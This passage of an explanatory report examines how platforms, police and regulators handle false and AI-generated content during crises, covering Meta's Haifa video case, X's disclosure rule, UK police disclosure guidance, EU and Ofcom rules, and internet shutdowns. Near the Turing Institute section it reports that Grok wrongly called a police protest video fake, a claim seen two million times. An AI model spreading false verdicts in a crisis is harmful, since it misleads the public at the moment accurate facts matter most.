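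The Myanmar case fits a broader pattern. In *Digital Responses to Crises*, the National Democratic Institute, a US non-profit, finds that platforms seldom apply what they have learned to countries outside Europe, the United States and other valuable markets. In *Regulating digital platforms*, the digital rights group Access Now recommends that companies allocate staff according to the severity of the threat to human rights instead of market value.

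### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted a video that seemed to show ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa, with the text "Live now" across the picture. The page claimed to be a news source, but the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. According to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the video received more than 700,000 views, and several commenters pointed out that AI had made it.

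The Oversight Board's full decision, published in March 2026, shows how many chances Meta had to catch the video.

| Warning sign | What happened |
|---|---|
| Six users reported the video nine times | Automated systems did not send it to a person |
| Meta's misinformation software flagged it the same day | It joined the fact-checkers' queue, and nobody rated it |
| The news agency AFP debunked a nearly identical video | Meta did not apply that rating to this copy |
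| The crisis protocol was active for both countries | Automated moderation stayed the same |
| The page had 161,000 followers and posed as a news outlet | Meta investigated only after the Board asked |

Meta had also declared the war a "Trending Event" to help fact-checkers find viral falsehoods. But its software regularly flags more posts than fact-checkers can review, and the company had no fact-checking partner in Iran. The text added to the video may explain why AFP's rating did not carry over, since Meta applies ratings only to identical or nearly identical copies.

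One of the people who had reported the video appealed to the Board, which took up the case in November 2025. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) defends leaving the video up on the grounds that it was unlikely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. Meta also decided it was too late for a label to be useful.

The Board then asked who ran the page. Meta investigated and disabled the accounts of three administrators. One had misrepresented their identity, another's account had the same owner as a disabled account, and the third had artificially boosted engagement. Disabling the accounts also removed the page and the video. Until then the page had been eligible for Stars, a programme through which viewers pay creators, but its earnings are unknown.

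### Why the video had no label

Meta has three labels for AI-generated or altered media. It adds the mildest, "AI Info", automatically to still images that contain a recognised marker from an AI generator. At the time of the Board's decision, it could not label video or audio automatically. These received the label only if Meta's policy staff intervened or users disclosed that they had used AI, which someone posing as a news outlet has no reason to do.

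Meta's stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", are for media that could seriously mislead the public about something important. Only its in-house policy teams can add them, after someone brings the post to their attention. Neither label reduces how widely Meta distributes a post, though users who try to share it may see a warning.

The Board ruled that the Haifa video should have carried the "High Risk AI" label. It also found several versions of the video on Meta's platforms weeks after the original post, all without labels. The ruling came almost nine months after the war, so it could affect only later crises.

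### What Meta agreed to change

The Board made seven recommendations, and Meta replied on 8 May 2026. Mansour's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* describes the reply from a Board co-chair's perspective.

| Recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Write separate rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Find dangerous falsehoods in a crisis without waiting for outside partners | Existing processes already cover this |
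| Show users provenance data wherever it exists | Partly implemented |
| Build better detectors for AI images, audio and video | Partly implemented |
| Mark everything that Meta's AI tools make | Partly implemented |
| Use the two "High Risk" labels far more often | Assessing feasibility |
| Publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI use | Assessing feasibility |

On the second recommendation, Meta pointed to the lists of harmful claims it prepares with experts before critical events. These lists could help with recurring rumours, such as that earthquakes are artificial, but they could not have included the false name of the Southport attacker, which nobody could have predicted. Mansour likewise calls for a response that also works in crises Meta has not foreseen.

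Meta can take a long time to assess a recommendation from the Oversight Board, in a few cases more than two years. According to Mansour, Meta has fully or partly implemented 75 percent of the Board's recommendations since 2021. That figure covers all subjects and counts partial changes, so it is weak evidence of how much Meta will do about AI fakes in a crisis.

In September 2026, the Oversight Board again found Meta's rules for labelling deepfakes inadequate, in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). The case concerned a November 2025 deepfake of a Scottish councillor. The councillor and another person had reported it, but no one at Meta reviewed it until the Board intervened. The Board made nine recommendations across this case and a related case about a Muslim campaigner, according to Constantin's *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*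 (2026). The councillor's deepfake predates the Haifa ruling, so the case can't show whether Meta's handling of such posts has improved since that ruling.

### X stops some payments

On 3 March 2026, the fourth day of the war on Iran, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X would suspend accounts from its revenue sharing programme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI made them. A second violation leads to permanent exclusion. 404 Media (2026) quotes Bier as saying that X will find violations through crowd notes and metadata or other signals from AI tools.

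Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) calls this X's first rule requiring disclosure of AI use, and a notably narrow one. The rule does not cover accounts outside the programme, or AI fakes of floods, earthquakes or terrorist attacks. It also leaves out recycled footage, such as the clips from the video game Arma 3 that people shared at the start of successive wars for a decade. Accounts that break the rule can keep posting, and their videos can stay up.

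The rule also depends on weak signals, since most proposed notes never appear and metadata is easy to remove. Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech calls the policy reasonable but doubts that X can enforce it without wrongly punishing accounts or missing many fakes. He is quoted in AFP's *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, the fullest report on what followed the policy.

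About a week after the announcement, Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told AFP that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI-generated content about the war. One paying account posted an AI video of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai on fire and ignored Bier's request to label it. The video stayed up and passed two million views. The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* quotes Bier as saying that X had found a man in Pakistan managing 31 hacked accounts that posted such videos.

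This evidence suggests the rule did not stop the fakes quickly, but it doesn't show whether the rule reduced them. Bodnar's remark came early and described only the feeds he watched. A fairer test would count AI war videos from accounts inside and outside the programme, before and after 3 March. If the rule worked, the number of videos should have fallen more among accounts in the programme, because they could lose income.

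Whether the penalty deters anyone depends on how often X catches offenders. Suppose an account earns $300 a month from ordinary posts and an extra $600 by posting AI war videos for one month. If X catches it and lets it keep that month's earnings, the account loses three months of ordinary income, or $900. Posting the fakes still pays unless the chance that X catches it is above

600 / 900 ≈ 0.67

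The threat of permanent exclusion lowers that threshold for someone who wants to keep the account, but it matters much less to a person with 31 hacked accounts.

X has since tried broader measures. In July 2026 it began using Grok to identify accounts that solicit engagement and remove them from revenue sharing, according to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026). Grok can probably judge whether a post begs for replies more easily than whether a war video is real. In November X was testing automatic tags for AI-generated posts, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). If the tags work, X would no longer have to rely on users to disclose AI.

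### TikTok, YouTube and the makers of AI video

TikTok has also asked users to label realistic AI-generated content since 2023, and YouTube has since 2024. One of YouTube's examples of such content was a fake video of a tornado heading for a real town. These rules have the same weakness as Meta's video label, since they work best on people willing to admit they used AI. The Haifa video seems to have begun on TikTok and then spread to Facebook, Instagram and X.

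Platforms could rely less on uploaders' honesty about using AI if they recognised the marks that each other's generators add to images. But in IPTC's audit, TikTok and YouTube missed some images from Meta's generator.

A rule about AI also doesn't cover falsehoods told by human presenters. YouTube, for example, defended the video that called the wounded Bondi survivor an actor.

Companies that make AI video tools have responded mainly by marking their output. X, for example, watermarks images and videos from Grok, but 404 Media considers such watermarks trivially easy to remove. According to a study cited by the Oversight Board, only some of the images and videos from Meta's own AI tools carried provenance data and received the right label. Meta has the least excuse for missing labels on this content because it controls both the generator and the platform.

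### Acting on posts or on accounts

Platforms label or remove posts one at a time, so a person or an automated system has to judge each one. Rules about conduct cover fake identities, artificial engagement and payment, and a single decision under them can affect everything an account posts.

Experiments suggest that labels work, but that the wording matters. In experiments that Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2024, almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. Labelling a headline as false had about three times the effect. An "AI Info" label could therefore make people doubt a genuine flood photograph that someone had sharpened with AI, yet do less than a fact-check to discredit a fake. The experiments tested headlines in a survey, so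 the results may differ for pictures in a crisis.

Labels also have to appear early. A label added to the Haifa video as late as crowd notes usually appear on posts would have come too late for most of its 700,000 views.

Demotion, or showing a post to fewer people, is harder to evaluate because users cannot see it. The closest large experiment, published by Andrew Guess and colleagues in 2023, removed reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of randomly chosen volunteers for three months around the 2020 US election. The volunteers saw less material from untrustworthy sources, but they also learned less news, and their political attitudes did not detectably change. Demoting only posts that fact-checkers have rated false should keep less news from users, but it depends on fact-checkers rating those posts in time.

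The Haifa case supports acting on accounts first. If Meta had disabled the administrators' accounts before 15 June, the page could not have posted the video. The Board similarly concluded that accurate enforcement against the accounts could have prevented harm that labels often fail to stop. But other pages would still have carried copies, and the administrators could have opened new accounts.

Account rules have little effect on people who post under their own names and do not need the money. Israel's foreign minister shared a video of a strike on Evin Prison in Tehran that forensic analysts later judged probably AI-made, although the strike was real. Only a label or other action on the post itself would have helped viewers of that video, or of the AI image that Iran's Supreme Leader posted.

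### The objection to removing falsehoods

The main objection to removing false posts is that people have a right to be wrong in public, and that a company that deletes errors will also delete satire, opinion and true reports it has misjudged. Such mistakes are most likely in the first hours of a crisis, when moderators know little more than users. Many true reports are still unconfirmed then, so a platform that removed everything unverified would remove them too.

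The Oversight Board largely accepts this objection. It holds that the wish to prevent people from being misled does not alone justify restricting speech. It applies a test from international human rights law, under which a restriction must rest on clear rules, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting public safety, and be the least intrusive measure that would work. The Haifa video exaggerated the damage from a real attack, but the Board saw no sign that it would lead to violence. The Board therefore ruled out removing the video as misinformation and chose the label.

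In the riots case, the same test led to removal. One post called for attacks on mosques, and the image of the giant man gave a time and place to gather. With violence already spreading, the Board concluded that milder measures would not have been enough.

Digital Speech Lab (2024), a group of academics, argued that Meta should at the very least have demoted the toddler image in that case, because the image strongly hinted at the false rumour about the Southport attacker.

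Board members disagree about how much labels can do. In the Haifa case, some argued that Meta should also demote deceptive AI content during armed conflicts, because such content can do serious damage without causing immediate violence. In the Scottish case, one minority thought even a "High Risk" label was too restrictive and preferred "AI Info". Another minority would have allowed Meta to remove the content as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few labels in practice.

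## What can police, emergency agencies and regulators do?

Police can publish basic facts about a suspect within hours, and emergency agencies can answer predictable rumours in advance. Both steps probably help, although few studies have measured their effect in a real crisis. Regulators can make platforms prepare for a crisis, but this takes months or years to produce results. Governments can act most quickly by blocking social media or the whole internet, but such blocks have a poor record.

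### Liverpool after Southport

British debate about early disclosure draws mostly on two attacks, both handled by Merseyside Police. After the Southport attack in July 2024, the force described the suspect as a 17-year-old from the village of Banks who was born in Cardiff, but did not give his name, ethnicity or religion. A false name for him spread despite this description.

At about 6 pm on 26 May 2025, a driver hit crowds at Liverpool FC's victory parade and injured scores of people. At 7.53 pm police announced that they had arrested a "53-year-old white British man from the Liverpool area", according to a Reuters report in Eastern Eye.

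Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute compared the two responses. They concluded that the fast statement undercut people trying to exploit the crash and helped prevent unrest, according to The Guardian's *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK* (2025). They also credited the councillors, emergency services and community leaders who repeated the same facts.

The statement did not end the false claims, and some users treated it as evidence of a cover-up. At 9.46 pm someone posted a picture of a young man, claiming that he was the real driver and that the police were hiding the truth. *How the Liverpool car-ramming sparked a wave of online misinformation* (Jones, 2025) traced the picture to a TikTok video of a man at the parade joking around in a policeman's hat.

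The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fuelling Hate* counts 55 posts on X with false or misleading claims about the driver in the two days after the crash. These posts received 29 million views, and only two carried a crowd note. Posts from selected news sites and official accounts received 24.7 million views, but that figure leaves out accurate posts from other accounts.

It is hard to tell whether false claims reached fewer people after Liverpool than after Southport. False or unfounded claims about the Southport attacker drew 155 million views over 12 days, or about 13 million a day, while the Liverpool figure is 14.5 million a day. But the two counts use different methods, and the Southport claims surely drew most of their views in the first few days.

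Stockwell found that 40 percent of the speculation about an immigrant driver came from inauthentic accounts. This limits what the police can achieve, because people who run accounts to earn money from views have no reason to stop when the facts come out. The other 60 percent presumably came mostly from ordinary users, and a police statement may persuade some of them. The 40 percent figure depends on the researchers' judgement of which accounts were inauthentic, and Stockwell's article does not give the number of posts.

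### Why two attacks cannot settle the question

Disclosure is only one of several differences between Southport, where riots followed, and Liverpool, where they did not. The Southport attacker murdered three young girls, while nobody died at the Liverpool parade. By the time of the parade in May 2025, courts had jailed many of the 2024 rioters, which may have deterred others. Police in Liverpool could also contradict the rumour by describing the suspect as a white British man. An equally full statement about the Southport suspect, whose parents came from Rwanda, would not have satisfied people who were angry about immigration.

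Most attacks do not lead to riots, so calm after any one attack is weak evidence that police disclosure prevented a riot. If riots followed 10 percent of attacks when police disclosed little and 5 percent when they disclosed early, there would still be no riot after 90 percent of attacks in the first case and 95 percent in the second. Researchers would need data on more than 400 attacks in each group to detect that difference reliably.

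To test whether early disclosure reduces false claims, researchers could count posts speculating about the Liverpool driver minute by minute before and after police released details about him at 7.53 pm, and compare them with posts after attacks where the police waited. These counts would be better evidence than whether riots followed, but they would not show whether disclosure prevents violence.

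### What British police may now disclose

In August 2025 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, issued interim guidance on suspects' ethnicity and nationality. At the time, according to the Law Gazette, the party Reform UK was accusing Warwickshire police of a cover-up because the force had not confirmed the immigration status of two men charged with rape. The College published the full rules on 23 February 2026 in *Arrests, charges and judicial outcomes*.

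| Detail | On arrest | On charge |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Only in exceptional circumstances | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Nationality and ethnicity, in high-profile or sensitive cases | Police "may consider" disclosing | Police "should confirm" |
| Immigration status | The Home Office decides | The Home Office decides |

When someone is arrested, a senior officer considers whether there is a policing purpose, a risk to public safety, false information causing community tension, or heavy media interest. These rules would have allowed the Liverpool statement but not required it.

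False names remain difficult for police to handle. If a journalist asks about a name, officers must "neither confirm nor deny" it. When someone has already published a name, a senior officer should consider further steps. If police deny wrong names, their silence about the next one would suggest that it is right. Merseyside Police took that risk when they denied the false Southport name the day after the attack.

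Under the guidance, forces should also watch for false information and act on it quickly, with cover outside office hours for critical incidents (Ponsford, 2026, *Post Leveson chill in police-press relations thaws after 15 years*). In the first hour, this may matter as much as the rules on ethnicity.

The policy had an early test under the interim guidance on 1 November 2025, when a man stabbed passengers on a train from Doncaster to London. The Independent reports that the police disclosed the race and nationality of two arrested men, one of whom was later released and never charged. Atkinson (2025), in *Immigrants falsely linked to UK train stabbing*, found Australian users still blaming "African immigrants" days later, although the man charged was born in Britain.

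### Objections to disclosure

One objection to disclosing ethnicity only in some cases is that if the police readily announce that a suspect is white and British, people may assume that any suspect they do not describe is neither. The only sure way to prevent this is to disclose ethnicity every time, including when the suspect belongs to a minority and the news may put that minority in danger.

Critics also argue that the practice accepts the rumour-mongers' premise that ethnicity explains a crime. The Runnymede Trust, a race equality think tank, objected that the August 2025 guidance repackaged an old trope about men of colour as a threat to white women. False information and media interest are among the criteria for disclosure, so people who stir up speculation can help to trigger it.

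The main counterargument is that people will speculate whatever the police do. Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, concluded that the authorities could and should have released more about the Southport suspect. On balance, the case for confirming basic facts quickly seems stronger when a false version is already spreading than when nobody is asking. It is weaker at arrest than at charge, because some of the people police arrest turn out to be uninvolved.

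### Rumour pages and advance warnings

A rumour page lists false claims about an emergency and answers each one, so journalists, councillors and aid workers have a single source to cite. FEMA put one up for Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and another after Hurricane Helene in 2024. PreventionWeb advises agencies to correct a falsehood without repeating it, which is hard to do on a page organised by rumour.

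No one seems to have published a measure of whether FEMA's page changes what people believe or do. The page had been online for about a week when fears of an armed militia interrupted FEMA's work in North Carolina on 12 October 2024. People who distrust FEMA are the least likely to look up its answers.

Controlled studies of corrections give mixed results. In 2020 John Carey and colleagues published survey experiments from Brazil in which corrections of false beliefs worked better for yellow fever, a familiar disease, than for Zika, a newer one. The Zika corrections did not reduce the false beliefs they addressed, and they made people's beliefs about other facts less accurate. Neither set of corrections changed people's intentions to protect themselves. The experiments suggest that corrections are weakest when a threat is new, as it often is in a crisis.

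Some false claims are predictable enough to answer beforehand, which researchers call prebunking. After a hurricane, people will claim that the government is withholding aid, and after a large earthquake in Japan, people will claim that it was artificial. The Seismological Society of Japan had already published a page addressing the artificial earthquake claim, but posts about artificial earthquakes still surged after the Kumamoto earthquake of July 2026. Some of the posts refuting the claim may have drawn on the page, so the surge does not show that it failed.

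Agencies can also warn about a type of deception when they cannot predict the exact claim. After the Southport attack, for example, the police could have warned at once that wrong names were likely to circulate. In the best-known field test of this approach, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements. Viewers were about 5 percent better at recognising the techniques when asked a question within a day. This small gain could matter across millions of viewers, but the test did not measure whether people believed or shared false claims, and it was not run after an attack.

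A warning about one specific fake can have a larger effect, though the effect is harder to prove. On 3 February 2022, US officials announced that Russia was planning to stage a video of a Ukrainian attack, using corpses and actors, as a pretext for invasion. Russia invaded three weeks later without making much use of such a video. The warning may have spoiled the plan, or Russia may have decided that it did not need the video.

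### Trusted local voices

The Turing Institute researchers recommend that community leaders and other people outside government repeat official facts, because many people do not trust the government or the police. A YouGov poll from March 2026, reported in Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026), supports their concern about trust. Government department websites were the only institution in the poll that more people trusted than distrusted as a source of reliable information. Two Full Fact staff add in The House's *The government must protect our democracy from serious information incidents* that 17 percent of people would not put their greatest trust in any of the listed institutions during a national emergency.

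The best-measured effect comes from Zimbabwe early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Jeremy Bowles, Horacio Larreguy and Shelley Liu (2020) worked with a trusted civil society organisation that had 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers, and randomly chose who would get its corrections of false claims first. People who had received them scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on factual questions, and the estimated share who broke lockdown rules was 30 percentage points lower.

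That is a large effect on behaviour, but only 864 subscribers, about 3 percent, answered the survey. The study also compared messages with no messages, so it cannot show that the same text from a ministry would have been less effective. And the organisation had built its subscriber list before the pandemic, while agencies cannot build one in the first hours of an emergency.

### The EU's crisis rules

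The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has two provisions for crises. Under one of them, Article 36, if a board of national regulators recommends it, the European Commission can order the largest platforms and search engines to assess whether they are contributing to a crisis, limit that contribution and report back. An order can last three months and be extended by up to three more. The companies choose which measures to take.

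Article 36 applies only to crises that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. A war or a pandemic could qualify, but riots in a few towns probably would not. Even a quick recommendation and decision would take days, and by then a false post has usually reached most of its audience. The article is therefore more useful in a long war than on the first night after an attack.

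The Commission had apparently never used Article 36 by the end of 2025. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, it used its ordinary powers instead. Within days it demanded information from X, and that December it opened formal proceedings. Its first fine against X, €120 million in December 2025, concerned paid check marks, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not false posts about the war.

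Article 48 covers voluntary crisis protocols, under which platforms might display official information prominently or name a contact for the authorities. In November 2025 the Commission announced it would prepare a protocol for incidents and crises.

The labelling duty in the EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2026, covers companies that make generators and people who use AI professionally. Professional users must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest unless someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. Purely personal use is exempt, so someone who makes a fake flood video as a joke need not label it. The Act can apply to foreign page owners if people in the EU use their output, but a European regulator has little practical power over someone in Sri Lanka.

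### Ofcom's decision

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, started work on a crisis measure on 23 October 2024, according to its timeline, and opened a consultation in June 2025. It published its decision on 9 June 2026, more than 22 months after the Southport attack. Under Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), platforms should prepare a crisis protocol and apply it when a serious threat to public safety leads to a surge of illegal content or content harmful to children. Some must also give the police a dedicated contact channel. After a crisis, platforms should record how well the protocol worked, and Ofcom can demand to see the record.

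The measures are changes to Ofcom's codes of practice under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom said in June that the changes must go through Parliament before taking effect. The UK Government has published a memorandum to accompany the draft changes.

Full Fact's *One year on, has the Government learned the lessons* argues that the proposed measures would have missed much of what spread after Southport, because most false claims are legal. Sending a knowingly false message in order to cause real harm is an offence in Britain. In August 2024 a court jailed a man in Derby for three months for pretending on a livestream that rioters were chasing him. But the offence does not cover people who shared the false name for the Southport attacker believing it was true.

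Ofcom has since suggested, in a letter to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*), that Parliament consider letting it order a platform to take interim action in urgent cases, with limits and safeguards. Ofcom must currently go to court to block a service or cut off its income, which is slow. The government is also reviewing the Act's existing crisis powers.

### The Turing Institute's recommendations

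In February 2026 the Alan Turing Institute recommended that the UK government write a crisis plan specifically for AI threats. The plan would include warning indicators, thresholds for escalation and agreed ways to share data with AI companies, according to *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026). The institute also wanted the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, to set up channels for sharing intelligence about threats, and asked Ofcom to examine the advertising income behind false news.

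For chatbots, it proposed a pop-up warning that answers are unreliable while an incident is unfolding. This is cheap and easy to test, but it suits a private chat better than a public reply. The Independent reports that Grok wrongly claimed a Metropolitan Police video of a protest was fake, and that the claim received two million views on X. Most people who read it there would never have opened the chatbot, so they would not have seen a pop-up.

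The institute based its proposals on existing research, 25 expert interviews and a simulated incident. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a related project by the think tank Demos, also used invented scenarios and identified seven areas for action. Such exercises are useful for finding gaps in planning, but they cannot show how much a plan would reduce harm.

The government does not seem to have published an AI crisis plan. Ofcom's protocols overlap with the recommendations, but work on them began 16 months before the institute's report. A planned national police unit to monitor social media for signs of anti-migrant disorder, announced in 2025, also overlaps with the recommendations but predates the report. In its 2026 report, Full Fact still found responsibility split between several bodies, and called for a national framework with thresholds much like those the institute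 proposed.

A seminar summary from CREST concludes that Britain has no central body that continuously monitors disinformation and issues national warnings. The government's National Security Online Information Team tracks online falsehoods, but it works largely out of public view.

### The case against emergency powers

Opponents of emergency powers over speech argue that governments would use them in the first hours, when officials know least and may be wrong themselves, as they were about the militia in North Carolina. Officials may also want to hide their failures. In 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published records showing that British government units set up to monitor false claims about COVID-19 had also logged criticism by politicians and journalists.

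The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises Ofcom, warns that overreacting to false information may be a greater threat than the information itself. It says the measures needed to eliminate falsehoods would end an open society. The committee does not measure either threat, so its warning is a judgement about values as much as evidence.

Internet shutdowns are the clearest evidence that official responses can do harm. Access Now counted 296 of them in 54 countries in 2024. Governments often justify shutdowns as a way to stop rumours and violence, but shutdowns also block warnings, calls for help and corrections. Iran cut most internet access for days during its war with Israel in June 2025, when Israel was publishing evacuation warnings online.

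Blocking social media or shutting down the internet does not reliably stop violence. Sri Lanka blocked social media after the Easter bombings of 2019 and again on 13 May, as mobs attacked Muslims. The attacks continued that day, and a man was killed. One case cannot show what would have happened without the block, but a study of Indian states by the political scientist Jan Rydzak (2019) also does not support the claim that shutdowns calm unrest. During internet shutdowns in 2016, violence rose more with each further day of protest than it did when the internet stayed on. Officials may impose shutdowns where they expect the worst violence, which would explain part of the difference.

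Democracies have used blocks too. France blocked TikTok in its territory of New Caledonia for two weeks during riots in May 2024. In April 2025 the country's highest administrative court ruled the block unlawful, because the prime minister had ordered it for an indefinite period without making it depend on whether milder measures were possible. The court would still allow a block in exceptional circumstances, if nothing milder were immediately available and the block lasted only until the authorities could put an alternative in place.
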